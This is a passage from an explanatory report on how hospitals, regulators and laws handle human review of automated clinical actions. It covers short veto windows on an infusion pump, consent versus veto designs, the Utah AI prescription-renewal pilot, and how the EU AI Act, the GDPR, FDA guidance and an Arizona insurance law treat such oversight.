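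There seems to be no study showing that people who take more than sixty seconds catch more errors than people who take less. The results from Amroze and colleagues suggest that the sixty-second cut-off would also be a poor way to tell whether a doctor had opened the patient's record. Doctors who opened it spent a median of 64 seconds on the patient, including the time the message was on the screen, compared with a median of 15 seconds when the record was not opened. A sixty-second limit would therefore flag nearly half of the reviews in which the doctor opened the record.

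A quick first look may also be the start of a longer check. Amroze and colleagues found that for another 330 messages, the doctor did something in the patient's record by the end of the next day. By then a veto window has closed, so the later check can't stop the decision, but it matters to a hospital that applies one review-time rule to all its software. Time alone is also a poor measure of quality, as Baysari and colleagues found with their students.

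The rule makes no sense for a sixty-second veto window. No review can last longer than the window, so the hospital would have to flag every one. If the rule is right that a meaningful review takes at least a minute, the window is always too short for one. Locking the button wouldn't help either, because a nurse who agrees has nothing to press, and locking "hold" would only help a wrong dose go through.

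A hospital can set a more defensible limit by timing its own staff in a simulation and recording how long the quickest nurse takes to find the seeded fault. If nobody can read the message, look at the sensor and compare its height with the patient's in less than eight seconds, a three-second review did not include that check, unless the nurse had already looked at the sensor. Each kind of action would need its own limit, and staff could get around it by leaving the message open, so a review shorter than the limit should prompt a conversation with the nurse and a few more seeded errors. Even in a review longer than eight seconds, the nurse may not have checked the sensor.

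## Choosing what happens when time runs out

Suppose a hospital tests a pump's sixty-second override window by planting 60 errors, and the nurses stop two of them. The hospital could lengthen the window, or it could change what the pump does when the minute ends.

If nobody responds, a veto arrangement harms the patients for whom the action was wrong. A consent arrangement harms the patients who needed the action and have to wait for it. If nurses are about equally likely to miss a right proposal and a wrong one, consent does less harm when:

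error rate × harm of a wrong action > (1 − error rate) × harm of waiting

If the software is wrong once in 50 times, waiting is the less harmful default only when a wrong action is more than 49 times as harmful as the wait, or more than 399 times if the software is wrong once in 400. A wrong action can be that much worse because waiting is often almost harmless. A change of cholesterol tablet can wait until morning, so even a rare mistake would justify asking first, but treatment for a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing can't wait.

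Waiting does more harm when the case is urgent, and a mistake does more harm when the action is hard to undo. Asking someone is useful only if they can check the proposal in the time available, because otherwise their answer will be little better than no answer.

| Option | If nobody responds | Harm the hospital accepts | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require consent | Nothing happens | Patients who needed the action wait | Waiting is cheap and a mistake is hard to undo |
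| Hold and call a second person | The action waits while somebody else comes | A shorter wait, and an interruption for the second person | The action is urgent and risky, and somebody is free to come |
| Start with a reversible part | A small or harmless part goes ahead | Too little treatment for some patients, a little unneeded treatment for others | The action is urgent and divides into parts |
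| Lengthen the window | The action goes ahead later | Every correct action waits | Checks take minutes or hours, and the action can wait that long |
| Act, then audit | The action has already happened | Some patients are harmed before anyone finds the fault | Harm builds up slowly and a person can still reverse it |
| Remove the person | The action happens at once | Nobody catches errors that only a person could see | The software does measurably better than its reviewers |

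### Veto and consent in cockpits and drones

Human factors researchers call a consent arrangement "management by consent" and a veto arrangement "management by exception". They have compared the two mostly in studies of pilots and drone operators.

Ruff and colleagues (2002) tested how many simulated remote-controlled vehicles one person could handle while searching for targets. People did clearly better when the automation waited for their approval than when it acted unless they objected (a veto arrangement). They also did better with the approval arrangement than with manual control. Another study compared four levels of automated support in a simulation where one person supervised four highly autonomous drones that had to destroy a set of targets within a time limit. There, the veto arrangement gave the best results on several measures. In related work, however, operators with a veto arrangement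 showed signs of automation bias.

These experiments don't show that either arrangement is better in general. A veto may well perform better on average when the automation is usually right and delay is harmful, yet still let through more of the rare errors. A hospital comparing the two for its pump would therefore have to count missed errors separately from overall performance.

Pilots prefer consent. In a survey of 206 airline pilots, most gave control as their main reason. Their preference shifted towards a veto when they were short of time, had a lot to do, or thought the task unimportant. Preferring a veto for unimportant tasks is sensible, since a mistake in one does little harm. Heavy workload is a worse reason, because a busy pilot is also less likely to notice a wrong action. More than three-quarters of these pilots said that automation had surprised them at some point.

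Requiring consent doesn't make people better at finding errors. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent instructions that the aircraft's automation could carry out once the pilot agreed. In each descent, either the instruction included incompatible goals or the automation was about to carry out a sound instruction in the wrong way. The pilots often missed these conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the automation was about to carry out the instruction wrongly, as Olson (1999) also found in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*.

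Like a pilot who approves a bad plan, a nurse who has to approve the noradrenaline may agree that the blood pressure needs to rise without checking how the pump proposes to raise it. But requiring approval does change what happens when the nurse is in the next room, because the pump can't give the drug until someone approves it.

A veto is also hard to time, even for someone watching closely. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods asked air traffic controllers, pilots and airline dispatchers to work through incidents in a future system where aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only for exceptions. Controllers wanted to step in early, but they found it hard to justify disrupting traffic at that point, and stepping in added to their workload. Stepping in late was just as difficult. Similarly, a nurse who presses "hold" on a suspicion may have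 to explain why a patient with a low reading went without the drug, while one who waits for proof may not find it until after the dose has changed.

### Opt-out orders with days to cancel

*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a timed veto, but the window lasted 48 hours. The trial took place in 15 community cancer clinics in Tennessee and included 562 patients with advanced cancer. Each Sunday, an algorithm searched the records for patients likely to benefit from palliative care, which treats symptoms and distress. In seven of the clinics, the patient's clinicians then received a message that explained the referral and let them opt out by replying with a reason. If nobody opted out within 48 hours, a nurse telephoned the patient and offered a visit.

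Clinicians let the referral go ahead for 265 of 296 patients (89.5%). In these clinics, 43.9% of patients had a palliative care visit within 12 weeks, compared with 8.3% in the clinics that left referral to the clinician. Among patients who died, 6.5% had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, versus 16.1% in the other clinics, though this comparison rests on only 20 patients who received the drugs. Quality of life and survival did not differ.

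This window was far safer than the one on the pump. It lasted two days instead of one minute, and a referral can wait that long. Before it opened, research staff had reviewed each chart and removed patients whom the algorithm had scored wrongly. After it closed, patients received a phone call and could refuse the referral. They did so much more often than clinicians opted them out. Clinicians opted out 31 patients, and another 99 never agreed to a visit.

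The trial can't show how carefully clinicians read the messages. The patients they opted out had much the same recorded characteristics as the rest, which could mean that clinicians knew things the record didn't contain, or that their vetoes were somewhat arbitrary. Parikh and colleagues did not set out to count unsuitable referrals that clinicians failed to veto.

A larger trial in 11 American hospitals tested default palliative care orders for older inpatients with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. Consultations rose from 16.6% of patients to 43.9% (coincidentally the same figure as in Tennessee) and came about a day earlier, but hospital stays did not get shorter. Doctors cancelled fewer than one in ten of the orders, according to HealthDay's *'Default' Orders for Palliative Care Speed Relief for Hospital Patients in Pain*, yet only about half of the patients got the consultation,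 perhaps because the hospitals lacked the staff to carry out the rest.

Chen, Cao and colleagues, in *Autonomous artificial intelligence prescribing a drug to prevent severe acute graft-versus-host disease*, tested an algorithm called daGOAT that analysed laboratory data and prescribed a preventive drug unless a physician vetoed it. The patients had received blood-forming cells from a partly matched donor, and the drug was meant to prevent the donated immune cells from attacking the patient's body, which is called graft-versus-host disease. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, know of no other published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing.

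The disease develops over days or weeks, so a doctor has much more time than the nurse at the pump. But the prescription depends on a predicted risk, which nobody can confirm by examining the patient. A doctor could veto the drug because of an infection the algorithm had missed, but could hardly tell whether the risk estimate was right. *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons* concludes that doctors and patients can be receptive to this kind of prescribing, and that other settings still need testing. Being receptive to it doesn't mean that doctors would catch its errors.

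### Holding the action and calling somebody else

A hospital that finds both defaults too dangerous can hold the action and call a second person, but the hold can become an indefinite delay. An 800-bed teaching hospital in Iowa had an alert for inpatients at risk of blood clots who had no order for a preventive drug such as heparin. When a doctor tried to close the patient's chart, the doctor had to enter an order, give a reason for not entering one, or "snooze" the alert for one hour. The designers meant the snooze for emergencies and missing information, but clinicians chose it for 67% of the alerts.

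The hospital then lengthened the snooze to two hours and later to three, expecting fewer alerts. Instead, alerts went from 168 per 100 admissions with the one-hour snooze to 176 with the three-hour one. The share of patients who received a preventive drug stayed at about 51%. Alerts didn't fall partly because an average of four clinicians got the alert for each patient, so when one snoozed it, another soon saw it. Some of these clinicians may not have been responsible for the patient. Ten of the 661 clinicians who used the snooze accounted for 17% of all snoozes, and several of those ten almost never made a decision.

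The alert was still useful, since it led to a fifth of the hospital's orders for clot prevention. But extra time didn't lead to more decisions, and a pump that let a nurse postpone noradrenaline could leave a patient untreated in the same way. A hold needs a named person who gets the message next and a deadline for that person to respond.

Calling a second nurse can still leave many messages unanswered. If each nurse misses three messages in four, both will miss 56% of them (0.75 × 0.75), and more if the same emergency is keeping them both busy. It makes more sense to call someone whose job is to respond.

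RWJBarnabas Health, a group of hospitals in New Jersey, did this with software that estimates every 15 minutes how likely a patient is to deteriorate. Becker's Hospital Review reports that staff first adjusted alerts that were too sensitive, then chose to send them to the rapid response team, which treats patients who suddenly get worse, rather than to the bedside nurse or the doctor in charge. Nahass and colleagues compared 23,132 patients in 11 hospitals before and after the change and found that deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. HIT Consultant (2026) reports an 18% fall after adjusting for how ill the patients were.

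The improvement can't all be credited to the automatic calls, because the hospitals also trained staff and added alerts to the record. Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index* reports that the researchers think the benefit probably came from the combination. A before-and-after study also can't rule out the effect of other changes in care over the same period. In another American programme, nurses working remotely reviewed each flagged patient's record before anyone contacted the response team, and deaths within 30 days were 16% lower than in a comparison group. The New Jersey hospitals saw their improvement without such a review, but the two programmes are too different to show whether the nurses' review helped.

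The New Jersey alerts didn't need a veto window because the software sent people to look at a patient. A false alert wastes the team's time and could delay their arrival at another bed, but it doesn't give anyone a drug. If software can summon a person without permission, someone in the room can make the harder decision about treatment a few minutes later.

### Starting with the part that can be undone

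The pump could use its sixty seconds similarly. When the pressure reading falls, the software could start the arm cuff at once and call the nurse. The cuff takes perhaps half a minute and uses a different sensor. If it also shows low pressure, the case for more noradrenaline is much stronger. If it shows a mean of 72 when the pump's sensor shows 50, the software could hold the dose and ask the nurse to find out why the readings differ.

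Checking with a cuff squeezes the arm uncomfortably and causes a short delay. A cuff can also be unreliable when the pressure really is very low, so the software should treat a disagreement between readings as a reason to call somebody quickly, rather than as proof that the patient is well.

The software could also raise the dose by a tenth instead of a half while the nurse is on the way. A patient who needs the drug gets some of it, and a patient who doesn't gets a smaller unnecessary rise in blood pressure. The hospital has to choose the size of the first step for each drug and prevent the software from repeating it until the patient has received the full increase with nobody there. Many actions can't be divided into smaller steps like this. Surgeons can't remove an appendix a little at a time, and a single dose of a drug may be enough to cause a severe allergic reaction.

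### Acting first and auditing later in Utah

Utah's prescription-renewal pilot shows how a regulator can move from consent towards autonomy without a veto window at any stage. In January 2026, the state agreed to let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew existing prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that 190 medicines are eligible, excluding painkillers, drugs for attention disorders and injections. The system asks the patient questions, reviews the prescription history and can renew for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

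The pilot has three phases, which the state set out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026):

| Phase | What a physician does | Closest level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| One | Reviews and approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | 5, consent |
| Two | Reviews each renewal soon after the system issues it | 7, act and then inform |
| Three | Reviews a random sample | 8 or above |

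In every phase, the system has to pass a case to a physician if the case falls outside the guidelines, is medically complex or contains conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. Moving to the next phase requires evidence of safety from the current one. Becker's also reported a threshold of 250 physician-reviewed prescriptions for each class of medicine. If physicians found no serious errors in 250 prescriptions, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the same rule hospitals can use for seeded errors.

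The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) runs for 12 months, and either the state or the company can end it at any time. It requires a monthly report on how many requests the AI accepted and denied, and how often physicians agreed with it in each group. Reporting on both groups matters because a system can look safe simply by denying many requests.

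TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them. So in about 6.5% of all requests, the AI would have renewed a prescription when a physician wanted more information first, and in nearly 9% it made a referral that a physician thought unnecessary.

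The 9% and 91% are not error and accuracy rates. Many of the renewals in the 9% may have turned out to be fine. The physicians also judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it had failed to ask about, and they saw its recommendation before deciding. Blinded review of a sample, with the patient's full record, would be a better test. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered part of this problem. It examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, and compared the advantages with the information doctors usually have when they renew a prescription.

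The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That answers the concern about the first phase but does little to address the next two, in which the AI will act before anyone checks.

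The pilot was still in Phase One about three months after the tool went live, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefit yet. Outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse. In July, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the federal Food and Drug Administration had signalled it didn't plan to intervene.

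Auditing decisions afterwards works better for prescription renewals than for noradrenaline. If a doctor finds the next day that a patient should have had a kidney test before getting more blood pressure tablets, somebody can ring the patient, who has probably taken only one or two. The exceptions are drugs that can do harm at the first dose, for instance because they interact with something the patient started last week.

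Random sampling in Phase Three protects future patients much more than current ones. Suppose one renewal in 100 is wrong and physicians review 5% of all renewals. Even if they recognise every error they see, the system will on average issue 2,000 renewals, 20 of them wrong, by the time they find the first error. Reviewing more of the unusual cases would find errors faster, as long as that is where the errors are.

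### Letting the software ask for help

Software could also act alone when its confidence is high and refer other cases to a person. LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 American clinicians who prescribe drugs, three-quarters of them physicians, about autonomous prescribing. The researchers described a system that would stop and pass the case to a clinician whenever its confidence fell below a set level. Its confidence would be calibrated, meaning that when it stated 90% confidence, it would be right about 90% of the time. Of the clinicians surveyed, 67.4% said they would not permit AI to prescribe without such a mechanism.

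No more than 5% of the clinicians surveyed supported letting AI issue new prescriptions without a clinician's approval, whether the drug was high-risk or low-risk. The most popular use was renewing low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions, which only 23.5% supported. Most of the clinicians worked in a single university hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues think the results probably skew negative.

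If the confidence figures are good, the gain can be large. Suppose 20 of 1,000 dose changes are wrong, and the 100 least certain changes include 12 of those errors. A nurse who has to approve only those 100 will find something wrong with about one in eight, which is often enough to make checking feel worthwhile. At 105 seconds each, the checks take just under three hours, compared with 29 hours for all 1,000. However, 100 patients have to wait for a nurse, and the eight errors among the other 900 changes go through unchecked.

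Those eight could include the misplaced sensor. The software receives a clean signal showing a pressure of 50, with nothing to indicate an error. A hospital therefore has to test whether the confidence figure falls when the input is wrong, as well as when the case is medically difficult. It also has to decide who sets the confidence level at which the software asks for human input. No answer won a majority in the survey, but only 5.3% of clinicians would leave that decision to the AI company.

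### Changing what the reviewer sees

If the hospital keeps a person in the decision, it can try to make the check more independent or quicker, for example by having the nurse commit to a view before the screen shows the proposal. In a trauma simulation by Mastrianni and colleagues, clinicians who had already chosen an answer mostly kept it when the recommendation appeared. This protected right answers from wrong advice, but it also meant that clinicians often kept wrong answers when the advice was right. The investigators didn't assign anyone to commit first, so the early answers may also have come in easier cases.

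Committing to a decision before seeing the proposal takes as long as an independent assessment. For the noradrenaline, the nurse would have to at least look at the patient and perhaps take a cuff reading, which would use half of the sixty seconds before the nurse saw the proposal. Committing first suits a consent arrangement for a decision that can wait, such as stopping a blood thinner before an operation.

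Showing uncertainty takes much less time, but there is less evidence that it helps people find errors. In one drone simulation, operators whose display did not show uncertainty visually tended to treat all probabilities alike. That is a reason to show it, but it doesn't prove that people would find more errors if they saw a low confidence figure.

LaRocco and colleagues asked clinicians what they would want the software to show. When the evidence left two treatments about equally good, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options, each with a confidence score. When the software had seen too few similar patients, 46.9% wanted only the data, with no recommendation, and 36.9% still wanted the options. Withholding the recommendation makes sense in the second case, because a guess on the screen could sway a clinician. These are preferences, and nobody in the survey had to find a wrong prescription.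 The survey also did not test how clinicians would feel about reviewing an unfamiliar patient in a hurry.

Supplying the deciding fact is the only one of these remedies that should make a check shorter. In the illustrative calculation, cutting the typical check from 90 seconds to 30 raised the errors caught in a sixty-second window from 0.5 to 3.2 out of 20. A line on the pump's screen about the bed and the sensor might shorten the check that much. There seems to be no clinical trial of such a message in a timed window, and the benefit may be limited. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, nearly half of the students who opened the page with the deciding fact still made the error. The designer also has to know in advance which fact will decide the case, because a message about the sensor won't help if the real problem is a kinked line.

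### The case for removing the person

If a hospital has tried all this and its nurses still stop more right doses than wrong ones, it has to consider whether they should have a veto at all. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, cites studies in which AI alone did better on complex medical reasoning than people who had access to the same AI. These results contradict the old principle of medical informatics that a person and a computer together will outperform either alone. The randomised trial of GPT-4 that Sánchez reviews had the same result.

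The argument is stronger for a short window than for medicine in general. In the illustrative calculation, patients would be better off if the pump acted at once, unless a missed error is more than about twice as harmful as a blocked correct dose.

But the studies behind this argument mostly tested reasoning on written cases. According to the article, reasoning tasks don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice, and many participants had never used an advanced generative AI system. People with practice might do better. In a written case, someone has also already gathered the facts for both the doctor and the model. At the bedside, a nurse can notice that the patient's hands are warm or that the bed has moved, but the software can't unless something measures it. A model that does very well on written cases could choose a dose from the readings more accurately than any nurse and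 still be unable to detect that a reading is false.

Removing the person is therefore suitable for actions where the software has good data on everything that matters, its mistakes are small or quickly reversed, and the hospital has compared it with its own staff on real patients. Even then, the hospital needs to limit how far the software can change a dose without a person, and it needs an automatic stop when two measurements disagree. In the noradrenaline case, a pump with no veto would have given the same wrong dose a minute earlier than the pump with a sixty-second veto, and a second pressure reading would have stopped either pump.

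## Whether a short window counts as human oversight in law

Suppose the nurse in the invented case never turns round. Nobody reads the message about the noradrenaline during its sixty seconds on the screen, and the pump raises the dose by half. The patient's blood pressure, which was already healthy, rises high enough to cause a bleed in the brain. Under hospital policy, the bedside nurse is the person who oversees the pump, and the log entry for that minute is "no objection". The family's lawyer asks whether that counts as human oversight.

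The EU's AI Act and data-protection law, US guidance on clinical software, and an Arizona law on insurers are all relevant to whether a short window counts as human oversight. None gives a minimum number of seconds for a review, and no court seems to have ruled on a clinical veto window, so how these laws and guidance would apply to the pump is partly open to argument.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the provision, lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. In paraphrase, with the invented case alongside:

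| What the overseer must be able to do | The pump, when the window expired unread |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults | Training could have covered the sensor's height, but nobody was monitoring the pump during that minute |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Training could have covered this too, but it makes no difference to a message that nobody reads |
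| Interpret the output correctly | The screen showed a pressure of 50, with no sign that the bed had moved and the sensor had not |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | "Hold" worked, but only at the bedside and only for sixty seconds |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | The nurse could still turn the pump down afterwards |

The supplier would probably argue that it had done all of this, since the pump had a working button, a manual and a training course that mentioned automation bias. It could also point out that the Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", in the wording DATUREX reprints. The family would reply that a button doesn't enable anyone to override a dose if a nurse couldn't reasonably reach it before the time runs out.

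The article doesn't settle the argument because it gives no detailed guidance on how people should exercise oversight to make it effective, as Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) point out in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*. They still think the EU's general position clearly rules out full automation of systems it considers too risky. On that reading the family has the better case, because if nurses usually can't reach the pump within a minute, it usually works like a fully automatic pump with a minute's delay.

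The supplier could also rely on the word "reverse", because the nurse could have turned the dose back down at a quarter past three. This argument is weak for a drug that acts within minutes, because the patient may already have had the bleed by the time anyone lowers the dose.

According to the full wording in Mishcon de Reya's reprint, the stop button also has to bring the system to a halt in a safe state. Stopping a noradrenaline pump completely could be the most dangerous option, since a very ill patient's blood pressure may collapse without the drug. The safe state is more likely to be continuing the previous dose and sounding an alarm. A supplier that fits a stop button without working this out may not have fulfilled the Act's purpose, even though the button is the Act's own example.

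The requirement about automation bias is harder to apply. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the Act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and examines how hard the awareness requirement would be to enforce. In the invented case, context was the main problem, because the nurse had a second patient who needed attention. A supplier can put a warning in the manual but has no control over staffing on the night shift. The early flight-simulation experiments on complacency also suggested that warnings may not achieve much.

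Human oversight is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists others, including risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and robustness. The family might have a stronger argument under those requirements. A pump that raises a dose by half because of one misplaced sensor, without a second measurement, arguably has a robustness problem regardless of what the nurse did.

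### When the Act will apply to medical devices

If the pump harmed the patient in October 2026, the family could not yet rely on Article 14. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July that amends the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. There are now two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the fields listed in Annex III of the Act, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives as including employment, education and access to essential services.
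- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, listed in Annex I.

Medical devices belong to the 2028 group (Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*) if they need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products against EU law (Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*). Pump software that changes the dose of a powerful drug would almost certainly need that approval.

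Some medical software is harder to classify. *Medizin-KI*, a German article on the deadlines, warns that some stand-alone diagnostic apps may fall under Annex III, depending on how regulators classify them, and so face the December 2027 date. It adds that the classification isn't fully settled even for established software that recommends treatments or calculates doses. A hospital that buys such software should ask the supplier which annex it is following.

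Even in August 2028, Article 14 may not apply to the pump in full. Lawmakers decided against moving medical devices to a different section of Annex I, so manufacturers will have to follow both the AI Act and device law. But the Omnibus limits specific AI Act requirements where device law already gives equal or better protection. According to Mondaq, the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to set out the details. The date for a particular pump may also depend on when it came on the market, because the Act has a grace period, whose scope the Omnibus clarifies.

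Suppliers also have little official help with the design. A system that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The rest were still in development. A manufacturer choosing between a sixty-second and a ninety-second window today therefore has no harmonised standard on human oversight to consult.

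### Whether anybody made the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, already protects people against decisions "based solely on automated processing". Its safeguards include a right to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, points out that most clinical AI falls outside Article 22 because a clinician formally makes the decision.

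A human reviewer is supposed to protect the patient, but the reviewer's presence may also weaken the patient's claim to an explanation, since the decision is no longer purely automated. If the reviewer does nothing useful, the patient may lose part of that claim without gaining any protection.

The answer therefore depends largely on how much a person has to do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. In guidelines endorsed in 2018, European data-protection regulators took the view that a token gesture is not enough, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The nurse had both, but having the authority to change a dose is different from taking part in the decision to give it, and nobody took part in this decision. The log helps the family if it distinguishes messages that somebody opened from those that expired unread.

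The hospital could argue that the nurse's veto was enough to take the decision outside Article 22, but it would then be claiming that the nurse shared in a decision the nurse knew nothing about. If the hospital lost, the result would also be odd, because two identical dose changes on the same night could have different legal status depending on which bed the nurse was standing beside.

A consent arrangement, in which the pump waits for approval, could leave the patient with a weaker claim than an override window would. Suppose a hurried nurse had pressed "accept" without reading the message. The patient would have received the same wrong dose, still without real review, but the log would show that a person approved it. To rely on Article 22, the family would have to prove that the click was a token gesture, which is much harder than showing that a timer ran out.

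Ankolekar also finds grounds for an explanation in the AI Act, but neither law specifies what a meaningful explanation of a medical decision has to contain. She suggests that a useful one would cover the system's recommendation, its confidence, its relevant limitations and the alternatives. For this family, the limitation matters most. To understand what went wrong, they would need to know that the reading came from a sensor thirty centimetres too high and that the software had no other measurement. Saying only that the software responded to low blood pressure would be accurate but nearly useless to them.

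### US guidance on urgent decisions

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical software as a medical device unless the software meets four criteria set by Congress. FDA (2026) explains its interpretation in guidance that it issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. To stay outside device regulation, software must:

1. not analyse medical images, or signals such as a continuous heart trace;
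2. work from ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result;
3. support a clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it;
4. let the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the clinician doesn't rely mainly on the software.

The pump fails all four criteria. It analyses a continuous pressure signal and acts on its own conclusion. It also fails the fourth criterion because its decisions are urgent. FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions allows independent review, because a clinician "is unlikely to have sufficient time" for it. A vendor therefore can't use the sixty-second veto to argue that its software only gives advice.

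FDA's 2022 guidance already limited time-critical software under the third criterion, and in January FDA moved that limit to the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach to such software is unchanged, and that FDA still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical. The move does make the reason for the limit clearer, because FDA now objects that the reviewer has too little time to review.

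FDA's examples suggest that it uses the term "time-critical" broadly. They include software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke, software that looks for signs of deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings, and software that uses readings such as daily heart rate to predict whether someone with heart failure will need to go into hospital. Some of the decisions this software supports probably allow hours. If FDA doubts that a clinician can properly review advice in such cases, a vendor seems unlikely to persuade it that sixty seconds is enough.

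One of FDA's reasons is that automation bias increases in urgent situations, because people don't have time to consider other information. Experiments on time pressure only partly support this, but FDA's simpler point that a review takes time doesn't depend on them.

The guidance isn't binding, and it covers only whether software counts as a device, not whether anyone oversees it adequately. A regulated device can still have a short veto window, as the wearable defibrillator does. In its summary for the ASSURE model, the regulator considered how many alarms wearers would miss, and it would probably ask a pump maker similar questions about nurses.

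For other software, adding a veto window could change the legal category. Suppose a program reads a patient's chart a week before an operation and gives the surgeon a list of options for managing a blood thinner, with the evidence for each. That program might meet all four criteria and so not be regulated as a medical device. If it instead cancelled the drug unless the surgeon objected within sixty seconds, it would be a medical device, because it would replace the surgeon's judgement and leave no time to review the reasons.

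### Insurers' denials and Arizona's law

The clearest legal rule on automated medical decisions comes from health insurance. Many American states require an insurer's own doctors to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled some of these reviews.

A Cigna algorithm called PXDX compared each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which the company considered it acceptable. If there was no match, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. According to former employees, the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign fifty. Company documents showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One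 doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year.

Reviewing 300,000 denials takes about 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. At a minute each, it would take 5,000 hours, the work of roughly 14 doctors employed full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that reviewing each denial by hand would require many more doctors, and that the system had saved billions of dollars. Any law that requires real review also requires somebody to pay for the reviewers' time.

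Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It called the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them "incorrect", but declined to give details. It also said no patient was denied care, because the reviews took place after treatment. When members sued in California over the same system, Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable", according to The Hospitalist.

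The timing Cigna pointed to is a real difference from the pump, because a patient can appeal against a refused bill but not against a dose already given intravenously. Nick van Terheyden, a physician and one of the patients ProPublica interviewed, appealed against the refusal of a $350 blood test, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. But Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal against these denials, so appeals were a weak check on the rest.

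Regulators doubted that such signatures were enough. Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who merely rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law, which requires them to be objective and flexible. That arrangement required a doctor's consent. A veto window that expires unused leaves even less evidence of human oversight, because nobody signed anything.

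The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) explicitly requires an insurer's medical director to individually review a denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must use independent medical judgement and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The law took effect after 30 June 2026 and covers refused claims and refusals to authorise treatment in advance.

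The law does not mention AI. An earlier House version would have barred insurers from using AI to deny claims on medical grounds, but the Arizona Legislature dropped the ban. The final wording still allows insurers to use AI, but it applies more broadly because it covers recommendations from other sources. That certainly includes a list of acceptable diagnoses like Cigna's, which might not count as AI.

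Arizona's law doesn't apply to infusion pumps. If a similar rule did, a pump that gave a dose because the override window had expired would break it, since nobody had individually reviewed the dose first. The law in effect requires the medical director's consent for every denial, so if the director does nothing, the insurer can't refuse the claim. That default suits insurance, because a delayed refusal rarely harms a patient.

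The law is much less clear about very short reviews. Signing fifty denials at a time is hard to describe as individual review. A director who opens each file for five seconds and then agrees with the software may or may not comply, depending on what a court thinks independent judgement requires. The state would face the same difficulty as a hospital reading its own logs.

### Who answers for an expired window

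The family may care more about who is liable for the bleed than about whether the hospital broke an oversight rule. Medical liability usually depends on fault. A court compares what the professional did with the accepted standard of care, often with the help of expert witnesses. The nurse has a good defence on that test, because looking after the patient in the next bed for sixty seconds is ordinary nursing, and the response times measured in Philadelphia suggest that most nurses would have missed the window too.

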